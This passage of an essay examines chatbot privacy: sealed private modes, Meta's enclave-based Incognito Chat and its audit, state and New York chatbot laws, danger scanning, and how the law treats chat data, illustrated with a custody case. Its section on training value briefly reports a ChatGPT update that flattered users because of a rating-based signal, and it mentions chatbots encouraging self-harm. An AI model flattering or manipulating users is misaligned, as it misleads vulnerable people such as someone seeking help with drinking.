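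Experiments support Hartzog on both points. More people consented to cookies when the banner hid the "reject" button, and Zhan and colleagues' sympathetic chatbot got people to reveal more without making them uneasy. But warmth is harder to regulate than a button, because a kind reply may help the frightened person with the headaches even if it also leads them to say more.

Rules on the interface limit what a chatbot may do to get users to confide in it, while rules on the architecture limit who is able to read what they say. Both are needed, because a chatbot that never presses users to confide could still send everything they say to contractors.

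### Sealed Mode

Christakis proposes that companies offer a Sealed Mode, a clearly labelled place for sensitive conversations, starting with health, where the system's architecture restricts what the company can do. Most companies' closest equivalent is a temporary chat, which stays out of the user's history and generally out of training, but the company can still read it.

In May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a text-only mode of its Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) calls it the first real deployment of something like Sealed Mode, though Meta had begun building the underlying system before Christakis publicly proposed Sealed Mode.

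| Part of Sealed Mode | Typical temporary chat | Meta's Incognito Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No training, apart from narrow safety exceptions | Generally no training | No training |
| No ads, and no use of the chat to choose ads elsewhere | ChatGPT shows no ads in these chats | Meta doesn't address ads, but cannot read the text |
| A health profile that works only inside the sealed lane | No lasting memory | No lasting memory |
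| Short retention | Up to 72 hours at Gemini, 30 days at ChatGPT | Nothing kept once the user leaves |
| No random sampling by reviewers; staff read chats only in defined emergencies | Staff may still have access | Staff can read only what a user reports |
| Strict control of staff access, with permanent logs and outside review | Companies rarely promise this | Hardware keeps staff out |
| Encryption to back up the promises | The company can decrypt the chat | The company cannot decrypt the chat |

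The health profile matters most to someone with a long illness. Christakis would let users store their conditions, medicines and allergies in the sealed lane. They could view and delete this information, and ordinary chats could not use it. The person with the headaches could then track the pain for months. In Incognito Chat they would have to repeat their history each time, so Meta's version is more private than Christakis asked for but less useful to them.

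Temporary chats can also be exposed, despite their name. Christakis points out that an official request to preserve data can override the temporary setting, and a court can then order the company to hand over the data it has kept.

People might use a sealed lane to hide abuse or crime, so Christakis would have it refuse questions outside health, run automatic checks for dangers such as imminent self-harm, and let staff read a chat only when a serious trigger fires. The headache message is also about money and a marriage. If the lane answered only the medical part, the person would have to take the rest back to the ordinary chatbot.

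Christakis leaves open who should check that a sealed mode is really sealed. The options range from a company's own declaration, which is quick but hard to verify, to certification by a regulator, which is more credible but may not keep up with changes to the product.

### How a server can answer a message its operator cannot read

When two people exchange WhatsApp messages, only their phones can decrypt them. But a large language model normally runs on powerful servers, which must decrypt a message before the model can answer it. Confidential computing protects the message by decrypting it only inside an enclave, a part of the server that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from the people who run it.

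The steps below draw on Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) and on NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), an outside review of an earlier feature that uses the same system. Suppose the person sends the headache message through Incognito Chat:

1. The app obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the user.
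2. The phone connects through a relay that belongs to another company, Fastly. The relay handles the phone's internet address but cannot read the message, while Meta receives the encrypted message without the address.
3. The enclave's hardware sends the phone a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The phone compares this with a public log of approved versions, which Cloudflare maintains, and sends nothing if they don't match.
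4. The phone and the enclave agree on a temporary key, and the phone uses it to encrypt the message.
5. The enclave decrypts the message, the model writes a reply, and the enclave encrypts the reply for the phone.
6. The enclave erases the exchange from its memory, having never saved it to disk.

Meta therefore has no text to train on or show to a contractor. Safety software inside the enclave can still block a dangerous answer, but Meta doesn't learn what the software blocked.

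### What an outside check proves

The fingerprint in the third step proves that the enclave is running approved software, but not that the software is safe or that the fingerprint covers everything that could affect it.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the security firm found 28 problems in Meta's system before launch, eight of them severe. In one, the server loaded some of its settings after the hardware had taken the fingerprint. A dishonest Meta employee could have used those settings to add a program that copied every message, and the phone's check would still have passed.

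The signed fingerprint also carried no proof that it was new. An attacker who broke into one enclave could have saved its fingerprint and keys, then used them indefinitely to make a fake server look genuine. Meta now restricts the settings and ties each fingerprint to a single connection. Before launch, it fully fixed 16 problems, partly fixed four, and deliberately left eight minor ones unfixed.

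The auditors found no fundamental flaw in the idea of enclaves, but they expect other companies to make similar mistakes. An enclave that no outsider has examined therefore deserves much less trust.

Even after an audit, the user has to trust several parties. AMD and Nvidia make the chips, and a flaw in them could expose the data in the enclave. NCC Group warned that users' anonymity depends on Meta not colluding with the relay company. Researchers have broken into enclaves by attaching equipment to a server's memory, and someone inside a data centre might try the same. Users also have to trust Meta's WhatsApp app, which handles the message before encrypting it. Outside experts can look for tampering, but Trail of Bits found that these experts could not yet fully rebuild the server software to confirm that it matches what Meta publishes.

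This is still a large improvement, because a Meta employee would have to break the hardware's protections or tamper with the software to read the headache message, whereas OpenAI can give a contractor access.

### Apple, Google and models on the user's device

Apple introduced a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. The company runs simpler AI requests on the user's device and sends harder ones to servers that don't store the data or give staff access to it. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of this work would move to Google's data centres, on machines with Nvidia chips.

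Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that the security requirements stay the same. But users now depend on more companies, and Apple cannot control its partners' supply chains as it controls its own. Instead, it keeps a permanent, checkable record of the Google hardware it uses, according to TechYes' *Apple private cloud compute ai siri intelligence wwdc* (2026). Apple (2026) has also published an Ernst & Young report on its controls over server setup. The report is useful evidence about procedures, but it cannot replace a test like Trail of Bits', which attacked the system.

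Google has used its own version, Private AI Compute, for some Pixel phone features since November 2025. Its main Gemini app still warns users about human reviewers.

Running the whole model on the user's device removes the server altogether. The user doesn't have to trust a relay or a data centre, and the device can keep a long history of the headaches without sending it to anybody. The difficulty is size. If software compresses each of a model's weights to half a byte, the memory it needs is roughly:

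4 billion weights × 0.5 bytes = 2 gigabytes

1 trillion weights × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes

A recent phone can hold a small model but not a larger one, which would probably give better advice about an unusual symptom. A local model also leaves the chat history on the device, where a spouse or a police officer with the passcode can read it. If the assistant searches the web or the phone backs up its data, some of the conversation still leaves the device.

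### What twelve states require

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots, nine of which take effect only in 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have procedures for responding to signs of suicide risk. California's law requires a reminder every three hours for children, according to TechInformed's *California passes SB 243*.

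A good deal of this is still disclosure, and there is little evidence that such reminders make people more careful about what they reveal. But some of the laws also restrict the interface:

- Washington requires companies to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age.
- Ten states have extra rules for minors. These generally require reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for staying in the conversation, and many require parental controls.
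- Connecticut bans companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.
- Several states forbid chatbots to pose as mental-health professionals, and Colorado extends this to lawyers and dietitians.

The ban on posing as a therapist also protects privacy, since someone who believes they are talking to a therapist may assume that a therapist's duty of confidentiality applies. Otherwise, the shared requirements that Tobey and colleagues identify do little to limit who can read a conversation. A company could follow all of them and still give the headache message to a contractor.

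### New York's law on minors

New York was among the twelve, and on 28 October 2026 it went much further. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors. Several of them could affect how much a child confides:

- suggesting that the chatbot is human, has feelings or has a personal relationship with the child
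- flattering the child
- asking about the child's emotions beyond what a direct answer needs
- encouraging the child to keep the conversations secret or to avoid seeking help from adults
- using what the child said about their health, wellbeing or personal matters more than twelve hours earlier, or in any previous session.

If a 15-year-old tells a chatbot at eight in the evening that they have hardly eaten for a week, the chatbot may not use that information at nine the next morning, even if the child never closed the conversation.

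LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, quotes Hochul as saying that chatbots will no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about a minor's health. The bill's clause on this only restricts what a chatbot uses during an interaction. It doesn't require the company to delete the log, and it probably wouldn't stop the company from training on the conversation afterwards or having a contractor read it.

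The clause could also make some conversations less safe. A chatbot could not use what a teenager said about their diabetes to answer their question about exercise a week later, or remember that a child talked about suicide yesterday if the child seems cheerful today. The law has no exception for safety, or for a child or parent who wants the chatbot to remember an illness. Lawmakers could add these exceptions without letting companies use the information for anything else.

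The law defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses, so it appears to cover ChatGPT. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version would cover tutoring tools and coding assistants. The final version exempts customer service, internal business tools, and research or technical assistants that cannot discuss anything else, so a general assistant that helps with homework would not be exempt.

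Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on them. The law voids contract terms that try to waive this liability, so a company cannot avoid it by having users click "I agree".

Vague wording may weaken the ban. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. An inspector can test whether a chatbot uses what someone confided the day before, but people will disagree about whether praise for a good essay is flattery. In September, California took a different approach, requiring companies to assess their chatbots' risks to children, show what they did about those risks and submit to an independent audit. This approach is easier to adapt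 to new products, but it leaves more of the initial judgement to the companies.

### Age checks

New York's law also affects adults, because a company may offer the restricted features only after checking that a user is not a minor. The person with the headaches would have to pass an age check before ChatGPT could use what they said yesterday.

Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* argues that a federal bill requiring parents' consent for teenagers' accounts would lead companies to demand identity documents or face scans to avoid large penalties, and that adults would lose their anonymity. This is a serious loss for anyone who confides in a chatbot, because an identity document links a verified name to what they confide.

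New York has reduced the privacy risk of age checks but not removed it. Until regulations set other methods, companies must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that either doesn't need a government document or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They may use the information only to determine age and generally must delete it immediately. It would be safest for an outside service to confirm only that the user is an adult, so the chatbot company never receives a name or date of birth.

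### Should the law require a private mode?

Reason Foundation argues that the federal bill would freeze product design by building every service around family accounts. Apple's experience suggests that laws could freeze architecture too. In 2024, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's own chips in its own data centres, and two years later Apple was extending it to Google's. A law requiring the original design would have prevented that change.

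A better rule would specify the result and leave the choice of technology to engineers. For example, it could require large companies to offer a mode, tested by independent experts, in which their staff cannot read conversations. This would fit Hartzog's preference for limits over detailed instructions.

Companies might offer such modes without a law, as Meta has. But the International Center for Law & Economics' *The Blind Spot Is the Point* observes that the design limits what Meta can learn, earn money from and later hand over, which gives companies that depend on data a reason not to copy it. Companies can also withdraw voluntary protections. Five days before announcing Incognito Chat, Meta ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram messages, saying very few people had turned it on. Incognito Chat is optional too, and the evidence on defaults suggests that most people will stay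 in the ordinary mode.

### What a sealed server leaves exposed

A private mode may encourage people to reveal more, as the students in Brandimarte's experiments did when they felt in control. Revealing more can still harm them, because the mode protects conversations only on the server. A user can take a screenshot, a relative can read the screen, and FBI agents found Heppner's Claude documents in his home. If Meta AI searches the web, Meta doesn't link the search to the user's identity, but the search engine still receives the words, which might name somebody.

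The label "Incognito" can mislead people. In 2024 Google agreed to destroy or anonymise billions of records of people's browsing in Chrome's Incognito mode, to settle a lawsuit by users who said they had believed the mode was private. Meta's mode of the same name offers far stronger protection, but its users still need a plain statement of what it doesn't cover.

The harder objection is that a company that cannot read a conversation cannot step in when someone is in danger. Christakis and Swire note that police will probably say this about threats of violence. They also mention the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, before which OpenAI controversially failed to alert the police. A company that can read chats evidently won't always act on them, though reading them has sometimes allowed OpenAI to report a real threat.

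A sealed mode also destroys evidence. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm themselves, the company would have no log for the family to find and could say it had known nothing. Christakis and Swire suggest judging companies instead on how they designed the model and its safety software. Investigators could test both without reading anyone's chats, but they might never learn what the chatbot told that teenager. The loss of evidence is a good reason to keep children out of sealed modes, but a much weaker reason to keep out adults who want to ask about a headache.

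## One conversation under each set of rules

A stranger who read the headache message would have little reason to use it against its writer, but some confidences would be very useful to a particular opponent. Suppose Ruth, who is divorced, has a court hearing in six weeks to decide whether her seven-year-old son will go on living with her. She tells an AI assistant that her depression has come back and that she is drinking a bottle of wine most nights. She is afraid to tell her doctor in case her ex-husband's lawyer finds out, and she asks the assistant how to stop drinking. The assistant needs to know how much she drinks, because heavy drinkers can become dangerously ill if they stop suddenly.

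Ruth is American, uses a free account with ads and has never changed a setting. The table compares five sets of rules:

- **Consent alone** means ChatGPT's current terms.
- **Defaults** keep training, ads based on chats, and human review for product improvement switched off until she agrees to each.
- **Loyalty** is a general duty with no list of forbidden uses.
- **Data limits** are those of the People-First Chatbot Bill.
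- **Design mandate** means a law that makes companies offer a mode their staff cannot read, built like Meta's Incognito Chat, which Ruth has chosen to use.

A question mark shows where the law leaves the outcome uncertain.

| | Consent alone | Defaults | Loyalty | Data limits | Design mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes | No | ? Probably allowed if it doesn't harm her | No, unless she agrees or the company is fixing a safety risk | No |
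| Advertising | Yes, though OpenAI keeps ads away from mental-health chats | No ads based on her chats | ? A wine ad would be disloyal; an ad for a clinic might not be | No ads based on her chats | No ads based on this chat |
| Human review | Yes | For safety only | ? Probably allowed if reviewers keep it secret | Yes | Only if she reports the chat |
| Retention | Until she deletes it | Until she deletes it | ? Probably as long as she wants the history | Five years at most | Nothing kept after she leaves |
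| Demand in the custody case | ? Ruth probably has to hand it over; the company may not | ? The same | ? The same | ? The same, while a copy exists | The company has no copy |

The rules differ a great deal on training, but the choice of rules matters very little in the custody case because none of them creates a privilege. The ex-husband's lawyer can ask Ruth for relevant messages without going through the company. If she deletes the conversation now, with the hearing already set, the judge could treat that as destroying evidence.

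He would find it harder to get the chat from the company. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars email and storage providers from giving message contents to a private litigant who has only a subpoena, but it is unclear whether an AI assistant counts as such a provider. The sealed mode protects Ruth best, but it may not serve her son, because the judge has good reason to want to know about her drinking.

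Government requests are still increasing. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for account content in the first half of 2026, nearly double the 75 in the previous six months.

### Scanning for danger

Ruth didn't mention suicide, but software would probably check her message for signs of it. Tobey and colleagues found that all twelve state laws on companion chatbots require companies to detect when users express suicidal thoughts and refer them to crisis services. Several laws also cover severe emotional crises, eating disorders or violence towards others. Companies can't comply without scanning what people write. Companies scan conversations with general assistants too. One of Anthropic's classifiers looks for suicide and self-harm in Claude conversations so that the company can direct users to help.

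Most of the people such software flags will not be in danger. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1,500 in every million. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

1,500 × 90% = 1,350 people correctly flagged

998,500 × 1% = 9,985 people wrongly flagged

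Only about one flag in eight would be right. The detector's rates are invented, but when the danger is this rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. False alarms do little harm if they only put a helpline number on the screen. But if staff review every flag, they will mostly read the troubles of people like Ruth, who are unhappy but not suicidal.

Trained staff at OpenAI assess flagged conversations. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company says it tells the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't named a target, a method or a time. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it said that, out of respect for users' privacy, it was not then referring self-harm cases to the police.

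Under those rules, nobody would report Ruth for her first message. But suppose she adds that she drove her son to school this morning before she had sobered up. That puts somebody else at risk, though OpenAI might not consider the risk imminent. Therapists and doctors generally have a legal duty to report suspected child abuse or neglect. Chatbot companies seem to have no comparable duty, apart from reporting child sexual abuse material, so their staff would have to decide whether to report her.

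Outsiders can't tell how well those staff decide. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company didn't say how many involved threats to specific people, how many led to charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. In one case, a Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI told the FBI about chats in which he allegedly planned to kill his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI passed on the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing error rates.

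The shooting at Tumbler Ridge shows the opposite danger. OpenAI suspended the killer's account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, but did not tell the police. It says the chats did not meet its threshold for a referral. Victims and their families have since filed 37 lawsuits, and British Columbia sued in September (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province wants compensation and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that suggest violence.

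The Korean lawyer 정 (2026) points out in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that in these cases a company that looks for danger may be more liable than one that never looked, because it took charge of the risk. That gives a company a legal reason to prefer a sealed mode, whatever its users want. It could also lead a company that does scan to report too much, to be safe. Readers quoted by Futurism fear that armed police will make a mental health crisis worse, and the site asks how OpenAI would stop someone from typing threats in another person's name to get that person's home raided.

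Much of the conflict goes away if the law separates detection from what happens next. In testimony to Maryland's legislature, EPIC (2026) proposed letting companies use what they infer about a user's suicidal thoughts only to carry out the crisis protocol. A company could then show Ruth a helpline number but couldn't add "depressed" to her advertising profile. Software inside a sealed server could also show the number without notifying anyone.

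Two parts of the conflict remain. First, somebody has to read a threat of violence before deciding whether to call the police. Second, Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to escalate repeated or severe crises, and software that keeps no record of earlier conversations cannot detect that a crisis has recurred. Short safety summaries of earlier exchanges do seem to help, although each one is also a new record of somebody's crisis. In OpenAI's tests on suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT's safe responses improved by 39 per cent with these summaries.

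Consent can work for this kind of monitoring if a company asks for it separately and in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative. If software and then a trained reviewer find a serious risk of self-harm, the nominated person gets a short alert that includes none of the chat. The user chooses in a calm moment, for one purpose, and can change their mind. Ruth should still check whom she nominated. If she chose her husband before the divorce, even a short alert would tell him what his lawyer wants to know.

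So on safety, sealed modes and strict confidentiality conflict with laws under which companies are expected to act on what they find. This conflict matters little for training or advertising, because a company can scan a chat for danger without using it for either.

### What the data are worth

If Ruth's chat is off limits, the company loses some advertising revenue and some material for improving its models.

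The advertising loss looks modest at present. Kraft and colleagues estimate that apps lost 21 per cent of their ad revenue after Apple introduced its tracking prompt. The same percentage loss for OpenAI would be about 17 of the 83 cents a year it earns from ads per weekly user. OpenAI would probably lose more, because those apps could still match ads to their own content. In a chatbot the content is the conversation, so without it OpenAI would have little information for choosing ads except facts such as the user's country and the time of day.

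OpenAI already keeps ads away from conversations about mental health, so a ban limited to conversations like Ruth's would cost it much less than a ban that also covered conversations about recipes and holiday plans.

A free assistant can also do without ads. Anthropic repeated in its July 2026 *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that Claude remains ad-free. Other companies may not be able to afford this. Anthropic has many business customers, while a company with a billion mostly free users might respond to a ban by lowering its message limits.

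The value of training on users' chats is harder to estimate. Anthropic released several leading models before it began training on consumer chats by default in September 2025, so a company can build a good assistant without them. But Anthropic presumably changed its policy because it expected the chats to help. No company seems to have published a comparison of the same model trained with and without such chats.

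More data from users can even make a model worse. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered people, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery. People often reward agreement, and Ruth might well have given a thumbs-up to an assistant that told her a bottle a night was nothing to worry about.

For finding faults, a company doesn't need everyone's chats. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice in one chat in 1,000. To measure that rate to within a tenth of its true value, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, a company would need about:

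1.96² × 0.999 ÷ (0.1² × 0.001) = 384,000 chats

In the earlier example of a chatbot with a million users, a neutral opt-in would supply about 3.8 million chats a month, ten times as many as necessary. Finding a fault that occurs once in a million chats would take a thousand times more, so the largest companies would still gain something from a bigger pool.

A bigger problem is that people in Ruth's position may be the least willing to share their chats, which would leave the company with few real examples of how its assistant handles a relapse. Paid volunteers and invented conversations could fill part of that gap. OpenAI has said it is developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

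Cost is therefore a fair objection to a complete ban on using chats for training or ads, but a weaker one to a default that users can change. It is hardly an objection to a duty to keep chats confidential from outsiders, since the companies already promise not to sell chats. Keeping chats for less time would save some storage.

### Limits on data as limits on speech

A company could also argue that these rules violate the First Amendment. Its best precedent is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Pharmacies were selling records of what each doctor prescribed, and drug companies used them to tailor their sales pitches. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and barred drug companies from using them in marketing, unless the doctor consented. The US Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three.

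The majority objected that Vermont had singled out one use of the records and one group of speakers. Researchers and others could have the same records, but drug companies could not use them for marketing. The court added that the case would have been different if the law had allowed disclosure in only a few well-justified circumstances, as the main federal rules on medical privacy do. The three dissenters considered the law an ordinary regulation of business.

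Vermont's law was itself a protective default, because marketers could use the records only once a doctor agreed. So an opt-in rule won't necessarily survive in court. Lower courts had already divided over opt-in rules for telephone companies. In 1999 a federal appeals court threw out a rule requiring the companies to get customers' permission before using their calling records for marketing, because regulators hadn't shown that an opt-out would be inadequate. Ten years later, another court upheld an opt-in rule for sharing such records with outside partners. Regulators had gathered more evidence by then, and sharing with outsiders is a greater intrusion than a company's own use.

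The People-First bill's advertising clause has the weakness the court found in Vermont's law, since it lets a company use Ruth's words to answer her but not to choose an ad. But it is easier to defend, because it applies to every advertiser and protects the person who confided the information, whereas Vermont was partly trying to protect doctors from persuasion. A court could reasonably decide either way. A general duty of confidentiality looks safer, because it resembles the medical rules the court mentioned with approval.

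Rules on what a chatbot may say raise a different problem, which is whether its words are protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered a lawsuit by the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected. The judge declined to hold, at that early stage, that they were speech at all, and let most of the case continue. Setzer's family settled in January 2026, so no appeals court will review that decision, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026).

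Later rulings have left the question open. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose refused to suspend a California law that bars websites from showing children personalised feeds without a parent's consent. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, attacks the decision for protecting a site's choice to remove posts but not its choice to recommend them. If that distinction survives, it might help states defend limits on tailoring a chatbot's replies to keep people talking. In September another judge ruled against xAI in its challenge to a Minnesota law on AI tools that undress people in photographs. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) suggests that the ruling was based on xAI's delay of almost three months before suing, so it offers little guidance on chatbots and speech.

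EPIC advised Maryland's lawmakers to ban only outputs that no company would want to claim as its own message. A ban on encouraging suicide is fairly safe from legal challenge, but a ban on outputs that "relate to" self-harm would also cover an assistant urging Ruth to see a doctor. By EPIC's test, New York's ban on flattering children is more open to challenge than its limit on using what a child confided the day before. Winters and colleagues instead base the People-First bill on the premise that chatbots are products.

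Bans on particular outputs are therefore the most vulnerable to free-speech challenges, and rules aimed at advertising are somewhat less so. Mandatory notices can also be challenged because they compel a company to speak, though courts usually accept short, factual ones. Free-speech objections hardly affect retention limits that apply to every kind of chat, or promises a company makes voluntarily.

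### Who can sue

Suppose the company breaks a data rule and uses Ruth's chat to choose her ads. She has lost no money and will probably never find out. Somebody else has to discover the breach, or the law has to make it worthwhile for her to sue.

Two similar laws on facial recognition show that private lawsuits can bring enforcement sooner, though a public official can win more money. Illinois passed a law in 2008 that lets individuals sue for fixed sums. Facebook users sued in 2015, and the company later paid $650 million to settle. Texas passed its law in 2009 but let only the attorney general enforce it, and he didn't bring the first case until 2022, 13 years later. Facebook's owner, Meta, settled that case for $1.4 billion.

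Officials may lack the money to try more often. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reports that attorneys general in many states frequently have to ask for funds. Some have acted on chatbots anyway, and Kentucky was the first state to sue Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Private plaintiffs have sued more often, and NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots. But many of those cases concern children or deaths, where the injury is obvious. Ruth's case would be far harder to win without fixed damages.

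Oregon's chatbot law offers fixed damages to individuals, according to Truyo's *AI is typing regulators are replying* (2026), but it concerns companion chatbots and crisis protocols more than the use of data. Fixed damages also don't guarantee Ruth a hearing in federal court, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that people must show a concrete injury even if a statute promises them money. Giving her chat to an insurer would probably count as a concrete injury, but a hidden use inside the company might not. Companies also reasonably object to private suits over vague duties, because a firm that can't tell flattery from encouragement may settle weak claims or make its assistant useless.

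The SECURE Data Act would leave Ruth worse off than many state laws do. CyberScoop's *House Republicans roll out national privacy bill* reports that the bill allows no private lawsuits and gives companies 45 days to correct a violation before facing formal sanctions. The company could misuse her chat, stop when an official objected, and pay nothing. Ruth's custody hearing is in 42 days, so her case would be over before the correction deadline.

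The bill follows an earlier attempt to override state laws. Axios' *California AI bill advances as moratorium looms* (2025) reported that Congress was considering a national moratorium on state AI laws in June 2025, while California debated SB 243, its bill on companion chatbots. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium the next month. A national standard could set minimum protections and let states add stronger ones, but the SECURE Data Act would prevent states from going further.

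Companies have had more success in the states. NPR found that technology companies contributed heavily to many state chatbot bills, and that some laws enacted in 2026 exempt most popular chatbots. Several states largely copied SB 243, which had become much narrower during drafting, according to Governing. Transformer describes similar wording about children in several states. In Hawaii's version, some duties apply only if the company has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, so a company may benefit from not finding out users' ages.

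Helping to draft a bill isn't improper in itself. Engineers know which rules are workable, and advocacy groups also write bills, including the People-First bill. The exemptions matter more than who wrote them. Ruth confided in a general assistant, so a law that covers only AI companions wouldn't protect her, however strong its penalties.

Enforcement matters least for a sealed mode that independent experts have tested, because the technology prevents staff from accessing the chat. It matters most for a duty of loyalty, because Ruth would have to prove what the company did with her chat and persuade a judge that this was disloyal.
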